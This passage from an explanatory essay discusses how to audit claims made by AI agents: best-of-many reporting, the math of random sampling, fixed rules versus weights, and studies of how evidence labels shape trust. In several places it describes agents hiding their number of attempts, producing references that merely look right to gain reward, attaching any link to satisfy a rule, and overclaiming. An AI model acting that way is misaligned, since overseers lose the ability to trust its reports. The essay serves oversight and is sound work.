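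Reproducing a result won't necessarily reveal that it was the best of many attempts. If the storage agent tried forty versions of its routine on the same sample of files and kept the best, a colleague who reran that version on that sample would get the same saving. To detect the problem, she would have to test the routine on files that weren't used to choose it. An agent's report should therefore include the number of attempts, and the log should be complete enough for someone to count them.

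### Auditing claims that are too many to check

A company whose agents make thousands of small claims a week can check only some of them. Suppose a share $f$ of the claims is false, a check detects a false claim with probability $d$, and someone checks $k$ claims chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false claim is

$$1 - (1 - fd)^k.$$

If 5% of the claims are false and a check detects 90% of the false claims it examines, 30 checks have a 75% chance of catching at least one. Raising the chance to 95% takes 66 checks. If only 1% of the claims are false, 30 checks have a 24% chance of catching one.

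The size of the collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 30 checks are about as informative for 1,000 claims as for 100,000. But an audit misses most of the false claims. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, checking 30 would find one or two of them on average. Because an audit is better at showing that a collection has a problem than at fixing it, the company should decide beforehand what it will do if a collection fails, such as check every claim of the same kind.

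A clean audit doesn't rule out a high error rate, and neither does an agent's record of twenty true reports. If 10% of an agent's claims were false, a check of 30 randomly chosen claims would still find no false ones about 4% of the time.

The sample also has to be random, and the agent must not be able to predict it. *AgentStripes* has the assessor repeat a random sample of the test runs that developers submit themselves, where possible, and count runs that fail the check only as documentation. Forged runs can never earn an agent more than four of the seven stripes, because the higher levels require tests that others can repeat.

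Random sampling suits claims with similar and fairly small consequences. A claim that supports an irreversible action needs its own check, because a sample with a 75% chance of catching some false claim in the collection could still miss this one.

### Fixed rules and numerical weights

A fixed rule such as "never act irreversibly on an unverified claim" needs no probabilities. People can remember it, a program can enforce it, and an agent can't satisfy it with an impressive report about something else. But the rule is crude, because it requires verification before deleting a folder of old screenshots just as it does before deleting the customer archive, and it might delay an urgent irreversible action.

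Numerical weights can account for those differences, but companies rarely have the rates needed to set them, and a calculation based on guesses can look far more precise than it is. The pass rates in the storage example are invented, and the credits in AgentStripes rank kinds of evidence but are not probabilities.

The guesses may not need to be very accurate, though. The company can work out how wrong each one would have to be to change its decision. With the 95% bar, the independent reproduction could pass up to 24% of the remaining false claims, instead of 5%, and still be sufficient. The starting probability could be as low as 17% instead of 50%. If the company is confident that the true figures lie within those limits, it can act without knowing them exactly. If the agent picked the best of forty attempts, the company probably can't be confident that the starting probability is at least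 17%.

A more serious objection is that agents may learn to produce references that merely look right if references bring approval or a higher training reward. If false claims passed the reference check 90% of the time instead of 30%, the probability that a claim was true after passing would be 63% instead of 84%. That is barely higher than on the agent's word alone, yet the claim would still be labelled "referenced". This risk is plausible but unmeasured, though researchers already suspect that training has taught models to overclaim in a similar way.

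Fixed rules have the same weakness, since an agent can satisfy "no action without a reference" by attaching any link. Checks that the agent can't prepare for, such as a reproduction by someone else or a random audit, are probably harder to pass without doing the work. The company also needs to remeasure pass rates periodically, especially after a new version of the model.

The two approaches work well together. AMV-Guard first applies fixed limits to an action's expected loss and its probability of serious harm. It won't approve an action that exceeds either limit, and it calculates whether another check is worthwhile. A company could similarly require an independent reproduction or end-state check before any irreversible action, then use rough numbers to decide whether a particular action needs more evidence. The rule is only a minimum, so in the $100,000 example the company should still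 keep its files even though the claim would satisfy the rule.

### How people respond to evidence labels

Whatever a level is worth in theory, its effect depends on what people do when they see it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and the third read an explanation by a language model. The published averages imply these rates:

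| What people saw | Time per correct judgment | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 91% | 26% | 3.5 |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 84% | 19% | 4.4 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 98% | 60% | 1.6 |

People who read the AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers, so their approval was worth no more than the agent's word in the storage example. Yet they were as confident as the others and trusted the AI that had produced the answers more. The instructions told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer. A label such as "checked by AI" could mislead people in the same way if the checker's real job was to defend the claim. (The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data,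 so professionals might be more careful.)

The three passages were a good compromise overall, but the group with the full text did best on answers that combined information from several parts of an article.

References also affect people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the citations were random ones from other questions. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. But *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including a large study that linked citations to less reliance on wrong answers. Citations probably help readers who use them and reassure those who don't. The second group may be large, since 22 of 63 people who had briefly used an AI research tool in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) said they would accept its summaries without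 further checking.

A label that names a person seems to work differently. In the course that Dang and Nguyen examined, study materials carried the label "AI-generated and academically verified" and the name of the tutor who had checked them. Interviews and feedback from 36 students showed trust in the tutor rather than the software. "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA [graduate teaching assistant]," said one. Another said the label had made him more critical, because he could stop wondering whether the material was right and ask deeper questions. The researchers worked from notes of informal conversations and had no group with unverified materials, so they couldn't measure the effect of the label itself. Students might also have trusted an unfamiliar name less.

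Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can stay in use after the checking behind it has become careless, for example when the amount of material grows faster than the time available to check it. They recommend recording who checked what, and when. With that record, a reader of the storage report could see that "independently reproduced" referred to Tuesday's version of the routine.

Labels also affect how people read unlabeled content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images in news posts, people became more likely to believe misleading posts whose images had no label. Evidence levels could have a similar effect if readers take a missing grade as a sign that nothing is wrong. Printing "unverified" beside a claim such as "ready for production" would be safer than leaving the space blank. But it might also make readers doubt claims that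 are true, since people in the same study were less willing to believe true posts when the image had a label.
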